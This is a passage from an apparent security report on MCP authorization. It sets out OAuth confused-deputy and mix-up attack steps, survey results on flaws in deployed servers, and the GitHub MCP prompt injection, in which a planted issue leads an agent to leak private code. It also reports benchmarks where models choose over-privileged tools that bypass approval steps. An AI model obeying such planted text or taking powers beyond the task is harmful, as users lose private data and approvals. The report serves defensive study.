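- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the calendar service, whichever MCP client is connecting.
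- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically.
- The calendar service stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval, so that it can skip its consent page next time.
- The proxy sends users to the calendar service without first asking whether they approve of the particular MCP client.

Only the last of these is an obvious mistake. The proxy may have only a single ID because the calendar service doesn't support dynamic registration, and many users would welcome skipping repeated consent pages.

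Suppose the developer has already connected the editor to the calendar, and the browser has the cookie. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives `https://attacker.example/callback` as its redirect address.
2. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts an authorization request for this client.
3. The developer clicks it. The proxy sends the browser to the calendar service with the proxy's usual client ID.
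4. The calendar service finds the cookie, skips its consent page and returns a code to the proxy.
5. The proxy exchanges that code for a calendar token, creates an authorization code of its own, and sends the browser to the attacker's address with it.
6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an access token and can use the calendar as the developer.

The developer sees no prompt because the calendar service recognises only the proxy, which the developer has already approved. The proxy is the confused deputy because it uses that approval for the attacker's client. Strict redirect checks don't help because the attacker registered the malicious address, and PKCE doesn't help because the attacker started the request.

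The proxy can stop the attack by keeping its own list of the clients each user has approved and checking it before step 3. If the client isn't on the list, the proxy shows a page with the client's name, the calendar permissions and the redirect address. The developer would then see an unfamiliar request to send access to `attacker.example`. The proxy must also prevent other sites from embedding this page in a frame, because an attacker could use the frame to trick the developer into clicking the approval button.

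If the proxy records approvals in a cookie, the cookie must name the specific client. A cookie that recorded only that the user had consented would repeat the calendar service's mistake. Under the same guidance, the proxy may store the `state` value in a cookie only after the user approves. The proxy checks this value when the browser returns from the calendar service, so if it stored the value when the consent page loaded, a browser that had only opened the page could pass the check.

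Phasing out dynamic registration won't remove the problem, because an attacker can also publish a client ID metadata document. A proxy that accepted any such document without asking the user would be just as exposed.

### Mix-up attacks

An MCP client may use many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the client receives an authorization code from an honest server and sends it to the attacker's server.

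Suppose an employee connects the editor to the invoice tool from the earlier example, and the tool's metadata now names `https://auth.attacker.example` as its authorization server. The editor opens that address in the browser. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to the company's authorization server, `https://auth.example.com`, with the editor's client ID, redirect address and PKCE challenge. The attacker's server can also change the requested resource to the billing server and the scope to `billing:read`.

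The employee sees the company's real login page and the editor's real name, and approves. The company's server sends a code to the editor. But the editor is treating the attacker's server as the one that issued the code, so it sends the code there.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the editor sends the verifier along with the code. The attacker can present both to the company's server, and doesn't need a client secret because a desktop editor doesn't have one. The audience restriction doesn't help either, because the attacker chose the audience.

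The issuer check stops the attack before the editor sends the code anywhere. Before opening the browser, the editor records the issuer of the authorization server it has selected, here `https://auth.attacker.example`. When the company's server returns the code, it includes its own address as `iss`. The two don't match, so the editor discards the response. If the attacker claimed the company's issuer in its own metadata, the editor's earlier metadata check would fail.

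The comparison must be exact, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch. After a mismatch, the client mustn't show the user any error text from the response, since an attacker might have written it.

The attack can still succeed if the company's authorization server doesn't send `iss`. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to reject a response without `iss` only if the authorization server's metadata indicates support for it. In this attack, the editor checks the attacker's metadata, which can leave this out, so the editor accepts the response. The protection therefore depends on the company's server, which SHOULD include `iss` but doesn't have to. The maintainers expect a later revision to make this a MUST.

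Another OAuth defence is for the client to use a different redirect address for each authorization server. Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, explains that this doesn't work with client ID metadata documents, because a fixed document can't list an address for every issuer a client might encounter. It works with dynamic registration but is laborious. Lauber also proposes that clients accept a matching `iss` value from a server whose metadata doesn't mention it, because operators often start sending `iss` before they update the metadata.

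### When the employer decides

At a company with 500 employees and 20 MCP servers, the ordinary flow could require 10,000 approvals, one per employee for each server. With enterprise-managed authorization, an optional MCP extension, administrators decide once which employees may use which servers. They set this in the company's identity provider, the service employees already use to log in to work applications.

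According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the process has four main steps:

1. The employee logs in to the MCP client through the identity provider, and the client keeps a signed statement of who the employee is.
2. To reach an MCP server, the client asks the identity provider to exchange that statement for an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), another signed statement.
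3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as which groups the employee belongs to, and issues the ID-JAG or refuses.
4. The client sends the ID-JAG to the MCP server's authorization server, which verifies it and issues an ordinary access token.

The employee sees no consent page for the server. Anthropic notes in its guide for developers that the MCP server receives the same kind of bearer token as before. The server therefore still has to check the token's audience and scopes.

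WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) dates the extension's stable release to June 2026. Okta was the first supported identity provider. Anthropic added support to its Claude applications, and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code followed. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it on the server side at launch. The extension works only if the identity provider, the client and the MCP server's authorization server all support it, so most companies will probably have to keep the ordinary flow for some servers.

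Central policy benefits a company because the data usually belongs to the employer, who is better placed than an individual employee to decide who may read it. Administrators can refuse an unknown invoice tool that an employee might approve after dozens of similar prompts. They also get a single record of access decisions, and employees are less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

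When someone leaves, an administrator can withdraw access in one place. The extension's documentation says this takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients", but access tokens already issued may keep working until they expire.

The main drawback is that employees no longer choose which servers their agents can reach. Model Context Protocol promotes the extension as connecting employees to the servers they need on first login. If an employee would have connected three servers but the company's policy connects 20, the agent starts each day with far more effective authority than it needs.

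A mistake in the central policy also affects everyone it covers. The first login becomes a more valuable target, because a malicious program that could impersonate a desktop client at that point might gain access to every server the employee is allowed to use.

Central policy is still the better basis for work accounts, provided it sets the maximum access instead of turning everything on. An ID-JAG can carry scopes, so administrators can limit a group to read-only access. The client could also leave approved servers disconnected until the employee needs them for a task. For personal accounts, no employer has a right to decide, and the extension's documentation calls the user-driven model ideal for consumer applications.

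### Agents with no user present

An agent that runs nightly has no user present to log in or approve a request. McAdams (2025), in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, notes that the original MCP authorization rules mentioned the client credentials flow for this case, but later revisions dropped it. The flow has returned as an optional extension, whose stable specification is dated 28 July 2026. Client support varies, and the extension is never active by default.

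In this flow, the agent authenticates to the authorization server as itself and receives an access token, without a browser or a user. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* allows two ways to authenticate. The agent can send a client secret, but anyone who copies the secret can use it until the operator replaces it. The preferred method is a short-lived JWT that the agent signs with a private key, which never leaves the agent. In one of the official code samples, the JWT expires after 300 seconds.

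The JWT must name the authorization server's issuer as its only audience, so another authorization server should reject it. A client secret has no such restriction, so the official samples also fix the expected issuer in the agent's settings. The agent then refuses to send its credentials to any other authorization server that an MCP server might name.

Since no user approves the scopes, the operator has to limit them when registering the agent. An agent that compiles a nightly report might get only `issues:read`. If it later needs write access, its request should fail until the operator has reviewed the change, even if that morning's report is not produced.

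## What deployed MCP servers do

Authorization in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is optional, and the rules described so far protect users only where developers follow them. The most detailed evidence of what developers do comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), in which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched the internet for MCP servers and tested 119 of them closely. The paper predates the protocol's current revision by two months.

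### How many servers require a credential

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected services, for text that MCP servers typically return, such as a session ID header. They found 28,715 distinct combinations of IP address and port. They then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

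| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server without authentication, as counted in the first row, may have nothing to protect. Zhou and colleagues inspected some of these servers at random, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, exposed by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers don't report how many servers they inspected, so we can't calculate a rate from this case.

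The shares are approximate because one deployment may occupy several addresses. When Zhou and colleagues later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they found that 387 (35%) were duplicates and 32 required no authentication after all.

### Nine flaws in 119 OAuth servers

The researchers needed a client ID from each server to test its OAuth flow. Registering by hand would have taken too long, so they selected the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic registration, in which a client signs itself up. They removed duplicates and 32 servers without authentication. They could not test another 573, of which 316 had enterprise access controls, 207 failed to connect or run properly, and 50 advertised dynamic registration but did not offer it. Seven more behaved abnormally, which left 119.

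Zhou and colleagues connected to these servers from Copilot, the AI assistant in Visual Studio Code, and used a program to check the traffic for nine types of flaw. Some checks only read the traffic, while others sent altered requests to see whether the server would refuse them. The researchers confirmed 325 of the program's 379 alerts by hand. All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw.

| Flaw | Servers | Share | Why it matters |
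|---|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any redirect address | 114 | 95.8% | An attacker's client can receive the user's authorization code |
| The server accepts client IDs that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% | The consent page may show a trusted program's name |
| The MCP server omits PKCE when it connects to another service | 12 | 10.1% | The second login has weaker protection than the first |
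| The server trusts a return address that an attacker can alter | 7 | 5.9% | The code can go to the attacker |
| PKCE is optional, or the server accepts the weak "plain" method | 81 | 68.1% | A stolen code may be enough to get a token |
| The consent page doesn't show the redirect address | 72 | 60.5% | The user can't see where the code will go |
| The server doesn't match redirect addresses strictly | 28 | 23.5% | The code may go to an address the client never registered |
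| The `state` value is missing or predictable | 3 | 2.5% | An attacker may connect the user's session to the wrong account |
| An authorization code works more than once | 6 | 5.0% | A thief can use a code that the client has already redeemed |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A total of 115 servers (96.6%) had at least one of the registration flaws in the first two rows.

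Open registration, the alterable return address and loose redirect matching are the flaws that can lead most directly to an account takeover. Each can send the authorization code to an attacker if the user opens the attacker's link and completes the login. Zhou and colleagues describe one server for each flaw. The first gives coding assistants access to an application's error reports, the second manages databases, and the third edits documents in a company's workspace. The researchers tested the full effect only in controlled environments and did not take over anyone's real account.

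Open dynamic registration normally accepts any redirect address, so the fact that 95.8% of servers (114 of 119) did so reflects a flaw in the method as much as in the developers' work. The danger depends heavily on the consent page. A careful user who sees that the code will go to `attacker.example` can refuse, but 72 servers didn't show the address. At least 67 servers (114 + 72 − 119), more than half, had both problems. The July 2026 rules require authorization servers to display the redirect address's hostname.

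The PKCE figure is probably less serious than it looks, because MCP clients have to send a proper PKCE challenge. A lax server therefore mainly endangers people whose clients break that rule. For the document server, Zhou and colleagues argue that optional PKCE made the loose redirect matching worse. But an attacker who writes the link can include their own challenge, so strict redirect matching was the more important fix.

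Such flaws also occur outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE could be weakened or removed at 43% of the providers that supported it. That is lower than the 68.1% rate among the MCP servers, though the two studies chose their samples differently.

Zhou and colleagues told the vendors about the confirmed problems that had practical consequences. Several vendors acknowledged them, and nine problems received CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Seven were for open registration, and the other two were for the exposed customer database and the document server. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many vendors fixed their servers.

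It recommends that authorization servers restrict which redirect addresses a new client may register, refuse requests without PKCE, and always show the user the exact redirect address. An MCP server that logs in to another service should also keep the return address in its own storage instead of sending it through the user's browser.

### Which servers the sample leaves out

The 119 servers are 5% of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found. The researchers selected only servers that offer dynamic registration, so the sample isn't random. Because 1,310 of the OAuth servers didn't advertise dynamic registration, the most common flaw can affect at most about 46% of OAuth servers, not 95.8%.

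The sample also provides little evidence about servers inside large companies, because the researchers excluded the 316 servers with enterprise access controls and search engines miss servers behind a firewall. A company that approves each client in advance would avoid the registration flaws but could still make any of the other mistakes.

The total of 325 is also a poor measure of danger, because a reusable authorization code counts the same as a flaw that sends the code straight to an attacker. The individual rows are more useful, especially to operators of public servers with dynamic registration, who should assume the first row applies until a test shows otherwise.

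### Why other surveys give different numbers

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) found that 8.5% of open-source MCP servers used OAuth, compared with 30.45% of the live servers Zhou studied. About 53% of the open-source servers used static API keys or access tokens. Of those with API keys, 79% read them from environment variables. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells a product for managing agents' credentials.

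The survey used a language model to classify the credentials mentioned in the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, and did not examine their code. The model could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers, so OAuth's true share could be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of those servers used it, to 34.9%, if all of them did. Skverer also reports that about 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages may be based on fewer than 5,205 repositories.

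Part of the gap with Zhou's figure probably exists because many open-source servers run locally, and MCP exempts local servers from its OAuth rules. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) also points out that some of the services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so the user has to supply a long-lived API key.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with 91.8% of 414 servers lacking OAuth. Padilla, an independent researcher, collected addresses from eleven sources, confirmed 640 servers in four scans during July 2026, and tested 414 of them. But the tests excluded servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, including those that correctly demanded a token, so 91.8% is too high as an estimate for all servers. The figure also counts servers that use API keys or static tokens as lacking OAuth. The comparable figure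 from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%.

Padilla found that 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential, in the only scan for which the paper reports this count. That share is well below Zhou's 40.55%, even though Padilla's method favoured open servers. The two studies found their servers in different ways, and neither figure is a reliable estimate for MCP servers as a whole.

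Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential. A few servers may account for many of these tools, and some of the tools may run commands only in an isolated test environment. If a tool does have access to a real machine, an attacker can use it to run commands there and look for credentials, without first stealing a token.

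In one case, Padilla concluded that a document-processing server could reach the internal address where cloud servers obtain their credentials. The evidence was that a request to that address took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for another destination. However, Padilla did not retrieve a reply, and the delay could also mean that the request timed out. The tool accepted any web address, which was a flaw in itself, but the timing is weak evidence that anyone could have obtained credentials.

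These numbers also age quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, examined whether servers check who is calling. If a server logs in to a user's account once, keeps the token, and accepts calls from any program that can reach it, a second program can use the account without logging in. The researchers analysed the code of 6,137 servers and ran some of them to check the results. They found that 2,846 (46.4%) either had no authorization or cached or reused it between calls. The rate among developer tools was 52%.

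Reusing authorization is dangerous only if more than one caller can reach the server. A local server that exchanges messages only with the program that started it may safely cache a token. The 46.4% therefore measures how common a risky pattern is, and the share of servers open to attack may be much lower. In a separate check of 87 popular MCP projects, Huang and colleagues found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. MCP's authorization rules require a remote server to check the token on every request, which would prevent one caller from relying on another's login.

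### Scopes, lifetimes, audience checks and clients

No published survey of MCP servers appears to measure how narrow their tokens are. A server that Zhou lists under OAuth could issue tokens that last for a year, permit every tool and work at ten other servers. Static keys are usually worse, but the use of OAuth is only weak evidence that a server follows least privilege.

The closest evidence on scopes concerns ordinary web apps. *OAuthHub* (2026) compared the access apps request with the access they need. Canvas, a teaching platform, requested full Google Drive permissions but read files only when students selected them for an assignment. Slack's Google Drive add-on asked to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's files, although it needed only to create files and change how users share them. The researchers observed 11 randomly selected apps, and for closed-source apps they could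 see only what happened on the user's side. They partly blame Google's scopes for being too coarse. Developers of MCP servers may face the same limit in the services their servers connect to.

Two of the missing measurements, scopes and token lifetimes, would be fairly easy to make. Many servers list their scopes in public metadata, and an authorization server normally returns a token's lifetime along with the token. Audience checks are harder to survey because a researcher needs permission to send a server a token that was issued for a different one.

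All of these surveys examined servers, so they don't show which clients follow the July 2026 rules. An internet scan can't detect whether a client performs the issuer check that Model Context Protocol requires, because the check happens inside the client. Someone would have to connect each client to a test server that returns the wrong issuer and see whether the client stops. It is easier to survey which authorization servers send `iss`, since those that do must indicate this in their metadata.

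A test server with two tools that need different scopes would also show whether a client keeps its earlier scopes when it requests another, as the Model Context Protocol recommends. WunderGraph warned in April 2026 that most clients didn't support step-up authorization, but that doesn't establish how clients behave under the current rules. A company choosing an editor for its staff would have to run these tests itself or ask the vendor for the results.

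### What the NSA and OWASP advise

The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), criticizes the protocol for making authorization optional and for not specifying how to refresh tokens, revoke them or prevent their reuse. It also says that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those with authentication often don't distinguish reading from writing. It gives no counts, but the surveys support the claim about missing authentication.

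The guidance cites the November 2025 revision of MCP and claims that the specification mandates nothing about token lifecycles. This claim is too broad for the current version because the July 2026 rules require authorization servers to rotate public clients' refresh tokens. It still largely holds for access tokens.

The NSA also warns that users give GitHub's MCP server blanket access to their public and private repositories. A classic personal access token does grant this access, but the guidance doesn't mention fine-grained tokens, which avoid the problem.

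Its recommendations deal mostly with the systems around the credential. Organizations should:

- deny each server the files and networks it doesn't need
- separate tools for public data from tools for sensitive data
- send outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only listed addresses
- log every tool call with its parameters and the identities involved
- scan their networks for unapproved or unauthenticated MCP servers

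These recommendations are sensible, and most work even if the token grants more access than it should. But the guidance barely covers OAuth configuration, so an administrator who followed it alone might never restrict a token's audience.

The NSA advises organizations to prefer a local MCP server for private data because this reduces the risk of leaks to outsiders. But moving to a local server can mean using a more powerful credential, as with GitHub's server. An organization that follows this advice should also choose a narrow, short-lived token where the service allows it.

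The guidance also suggests signing MCP messages and giving each one an expiry time. A signature over the whole message would stop a thief from attaching a captured DPoP proof to a different tool call, which DPoP alone doesn't prevent. MCP doesn't define such signatures, so for now the client's and server's developers would have to agree on a format.

OWASP, a foundation best known for its lists of common security risks in web applications, has a Top 10 for MCP that is still in beta. Four of its entries bear directly on credentials:

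| Entry | Risk |
|---|---|
| MCP01 | Long-lived or hard-coded tokens, and secrets in the model's memory or in logs |
| MCP02 | Permissions that expand over time |
| MCP07 | Missing or weak checks of identity and access |
| MCP09 | MCP servers that staff run without the organization's approval |

The project promises concrete recommendations, but its main page mostly describes the risks. Nordic APIs' separate *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* advises developers to keep secrets in a vault and issue short-lived tokens limited to one agent or tool. In MCP, limiting a token to one tool requires a scope for that tool.

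OWASP gives no figures for how common each risk is, so its list gives an administrator no reason to treat MCP07 as less urgent than MCP03, which covers malicious tools. The labels can be confusing because Padilla's study uses them for a different list, in which MCP08 means weak authentication rather than missing logs, as it does in OWASP's list.

The entry on unapproved servers, MCP09, describes developers who set up a server for an experiment and leave it with default credentials or loose settings. The customer database that Zhou and colleagues found was also meant for internal use only. A routine scan like those the NSA recommends could have alerted its owner before outsiders found it.

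## When the agent is misled within its permissions

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that a stranger could get an agent to expose its user's private code without stealing a credential. The stranger files an issue in a public repository and includes instructions for any agent that reads it. The user's agent reads the issue through GitHub's MCP server, follows the instructions and leaks data from private repositories.

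In the demonstration, the user had a public and a private repository and worked in Claude Desktop. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack needed no bug in the server. The agent could read the private repository because the server accessed GitHub through the user's account. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers called the problem architectural. Developers could avoid it by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow".

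### Which limits on the token would have helped

An audience restriction wouldn't have helped, because the client sent the token only to its intended recipient. Binding the token to a key wouldn't have helped either, because the client making the calls held the key.

A shorter token lifetime would not have stopped the attack either. A malicious issue can sit in a repository for weeks and takes effect when an agent reads it, and at that point the agent's client has a working token.

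Scope is the only property of the token that could have stopped the attack, and limiting which repositories it covered would have protected the code better than limiting it to read access. A read-only token for all the user's repositories would have kept the agent from publishing anything through GitHub, but the agent could still have read the private code and might have sent it out through another connected tool. A token for the public repository alone would have stopped the attack even with write access, because the agent would have had no private code to publish.

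This works as long as the user's task involves one repository. If the user asks the agent to copy a function from a private project into a public one, the token must cover both, and the same issue becomes dangerous again.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

This attack combines access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data leak.

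| What the agent has | What a malicious issue can still do |
|---|---|
| Untrusted text and private data | Distort the agent's answer, but not send the data to the attacker |
| Untrusted text and a way to act | Make the agent post spam or close issues, but not reveal private data |
| Private data and a way to act | Nothing, because the agent never reads the issue |

In October 2025 Meta turned this idea into the Agents Rule of Two. In the version that Parkinson and colleagues use, an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and an external or state-changing channel. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions that change something without sending data anywhere, such as deleting a file.

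The rule would forbid both the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, since each combined all three properties. It would also forbid the assistant that answers customers' emails, so its owner would have to approve each exception or have a trusted program clean the strangers' messages before another session uses them.

Withdrawing a permission halfway through a session doesn't make the other two safe. If the agent has read a private file, the file's contents stay in the model's context after the token expires. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the properties "sticky", so a session that has accessed sensitive data counts as having it until the host discards the context.

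Someone also has to label the tools correctly. A tool that fetches web pages looks read-only, but an agent can use it to send private data out by putting the data in the address it fetches. The rule addresses manipulation by outsiders, so it would not necessarily have saved PocketOS's database. Nobody has reported that an outsider's text misled the agent in that case.

Even so, the Rule of Two is a good default. An administrator can apply it by looking at the list of connected tools, without predicting what the model will do. But it rules out a lot of useful work along with the attacks.

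### Permissions derived from the task

Another approach is to work out from the user's request which calls the agent may make. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system that does this for each call and its arguments.

Suppose a user writes: "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." PAuth handles the request as follows:

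1. The user signs the text. A proxy sends it to both banks' servers, along with descriptions of all the connected tools.
2. A language model at each server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The server never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts from the program the conditions and calculations behind each call to that server. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice.
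4. When the agent makes a call, the server accepts it if it matches the slice and otherwise asks the user.

In simplified form, Chase's slice would be:

```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance("my card")
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("my account", "my card", balance / 4)
```

If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300 to the card. The user is asked about a transfer of $301, or of $300 to anyone else.

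Chase can't rely on the agent to report the balance accurately, so Citi returns the balance in an envelope, a signed record that ties it to the request that produced it. The agent passes the envelope to Chase, which verifies Citi's signature and does the division itself.

An ordinary spending limit is much looser. Under a $500 cap, an agent told to pay $100 can pay $499. Rich authorization requests can fix the exact amount, but the user has to know that amount when approving the request, whereas a slice can contain a formula.

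In the GitHub case, the request "summarise the open issues in `web-shop`" would produce a slice that permits `list_issues` for that repository. A call to read a file in a private repository wouldn't match the slice, whatever instructions the malicious issue contained.

#### How well it worked

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. They also made 634 adversarial calls that changed an amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition. PAuth intercepted all 634. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without prompting the user. The other 29 left out details or referred to a file or message. After the researchers rewrote those 29, all 100 went through.

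The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model. It spared users many approvals, since 44 of the tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five.

These results are strong, but the test conditions favoured the method. The researchers wrote the adversarial calls and the clearer task descriptions, and they say that the benchmark suits their method. Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. In these results, "blocked" means that the server asks the user for approval. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command when shown an approval prompt, so a blocked call may still go through. PAuth's prompts would at least be rarer and would include the amount and the recipient.

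#### When the translation is wrong

PAuth requires trusting the server's model instead of the agent's. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would nearly always be harmless because the server rejects any call its rules don't permit. A wrong rule would therefore block legitimate calls, and an attacker's call would match it only by coincidence.

This holds for a wrong account number, but not for a missing condition. If the model left out `balance > 1000`, Chase would accept a payment the user had ruled out, with no coincidence needed. The researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no such error, though longer requests with several exceptions would be a harder test.

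An attacker might also mislead the translator through tool descriptions. The server's model receives the descriptions of every connected tool, and a malicious server writes its own. Sharma and colleagues say that nobody can inject a prompt into the model because it has no access to outside data, but they don't report testing it against malicious descriptions.

Rewriting vague tasks is another weak point. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the third address in a contacts file, the agent can look up the address, add it to the task and ask the user to sign the new text. A misled agent could insert an attacker's address. PAuth highlights the inserted text and relies on the user to notice. There is some reason to hope users will, since users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected far more plans than individual commands.

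PAuth suits payments and bookings best, because the user can state in advance what should happen. It helps little with open-ended tasks such as "fix the failing build". The whole task is also visible to every server, including the parts that concern other companies.

### Authority that grows and shrinks

For such tasks, the agent needs a way to gain authority as it works. MCP's step-up authorization provides one, but the token's permissions then accumulate. Parkinson and colleagues propose an "elastic" model in which the permissions shrink again.

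The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, such as reading the issues of two public repositories. It can request more within limits that its owner has set. A ceiling forbids certain combinations outright, including having all three properties in the Rule of Two at once. Each extension is a lease that expires automatically, after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in the paper's example. Holding a lease uses up a budget that refills slowly. If the budget runs out, the service that issues the credentials withdraws everything above the baseline.

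The price per minute is

`s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)`

Here w is the weight of each extra permission, 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

`s = 1 / (1 − φ)`

where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, counting the new request.

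| Properties present | φ | s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One of three | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two of three | 2/3 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | Refused |

In the last row, the formula would divide by zero. The issuer refuses the request before calculating a price, so no budget can buy the full combination.

Suppose the agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public issues, which count as untrusted input, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds an external channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute.

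An agent that considers prices reads the code for six minutes, which costs 9 units. It then requests write access, and because this is a second request, holding both permissions costs 14 units a minute instead of 12. After another six minutes it releases both, having spent 9 + 84 = 93 units. Holding both for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 of its 600 units.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack like the one on GitHub. A malicious issue makes the agent request access to one private repository after another. The price rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the agent gets eight repositories before it can't afford a ninth. The owner then receives one question about 22 repositories instead of 22 questions. When the agent tries to open a public pull request, the ceiling blocks it.

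So the ceiling prevented the leak, and the budget only limited how much private code the agent could reach. The researchers acknowledge that the multiplier and the visible prices add no guarantee of their own. They also note that a misled agent could halt legitimate work by spending the whole budget, and could use high prices to find sensitive data.

The elastic model has been proposed but not evaluated. The figures come from a short simulation whose designers chose settings to make the behaviour visible. Nobody has yet shown that an owner could set the prices so that ordinary tasks rarely run out of budget.

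### Do models choose the less powerful tool?

Prices can only influence a model that prefers cheaper permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what models do without such prices. In its benchmark, six of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

Each of its 544 scenarios gives the model a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three tools have ordinary permissions, and three have more power than the task needs, for example because they bypass an approval step. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call succeeds. The powerful tools always work. The model has five turns, and using a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones counts as a violation.

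The rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers. GPT-5.2 committed 53 violations, five on the first call and 48 after one or two ordinary tools had failed.

The 30% figure therefore mostly describes how models react to errors. In a later test without the errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. Real services don't fail on every first call, so 30% is too high an estimate for ordinary work. But services do go down, and an attacker who controls a tool can make it return errors.

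The benchmark doesn't count it as a violation when a model tries each ordinary tool once and then switches to a powerful one, even though the model only needed to retry an ordinary tool.

#### Training, instructions and labels

Yang and colleagues found that training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to prefer weaker tools. The training cut one model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its least-privilege violations rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to follow least privilege reduced violations, but less effectively once tools had started to fail.

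Training that targeted the problem directly worked better. Rewarding models for finishing tasks with ordinary tools reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 64.9% to 27.0% and barely changed its results on general tests. Ordinary tools in the training scenarios also failed once and then worked, so the model may partly have learned that retrying works in this simulation.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, took up the question that the elastic proposal had left open. They ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description with its type of permission and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes were only information, and the model could ignore them. For the largest Qwen model, the results were:

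| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to follow least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the violations by the benchmark's definition, but the model still used a powerful tool nearly as often, mostly after trying the ordinary tools first. The instruction was to retry at the same level, which was the right response to the situation. Labels that gave an irrelevant figure, the tool's typical response time, didn't reduce violations on any of the eight models, so the effect came from the information about privilege.

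A cautious model may also get little done. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool but completed only 19.9% of the tasks without extra help, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. For a user, an unfinished task is still better than an unnecessary change to a production database.

These labels were fixed numbers, so the experiment didn't test prices that change with what the agent holds and draw on a real budget, as the elastic model's would. Even the best combination for the tested model left a powerful tool in use in 39.3% of scenarios, which shows that a deployment shouldn't rely on the model's preferences. If the agent's credential doesn't cover the powerful tools, the agent can't use them even if the model chooses them.

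### Checking each call outside the model

A program between the model and the service can check each call's arguments against fixed rules. For the summary of `web-shop`, the rules might be:

```text
allow  list_issues        if owner = "example-org" and repo = "web-shop"
allow  get_file_contents  if owner = "example-org" and repo = "web-shop"
ask    add_issue_comment
deny   everything else
```

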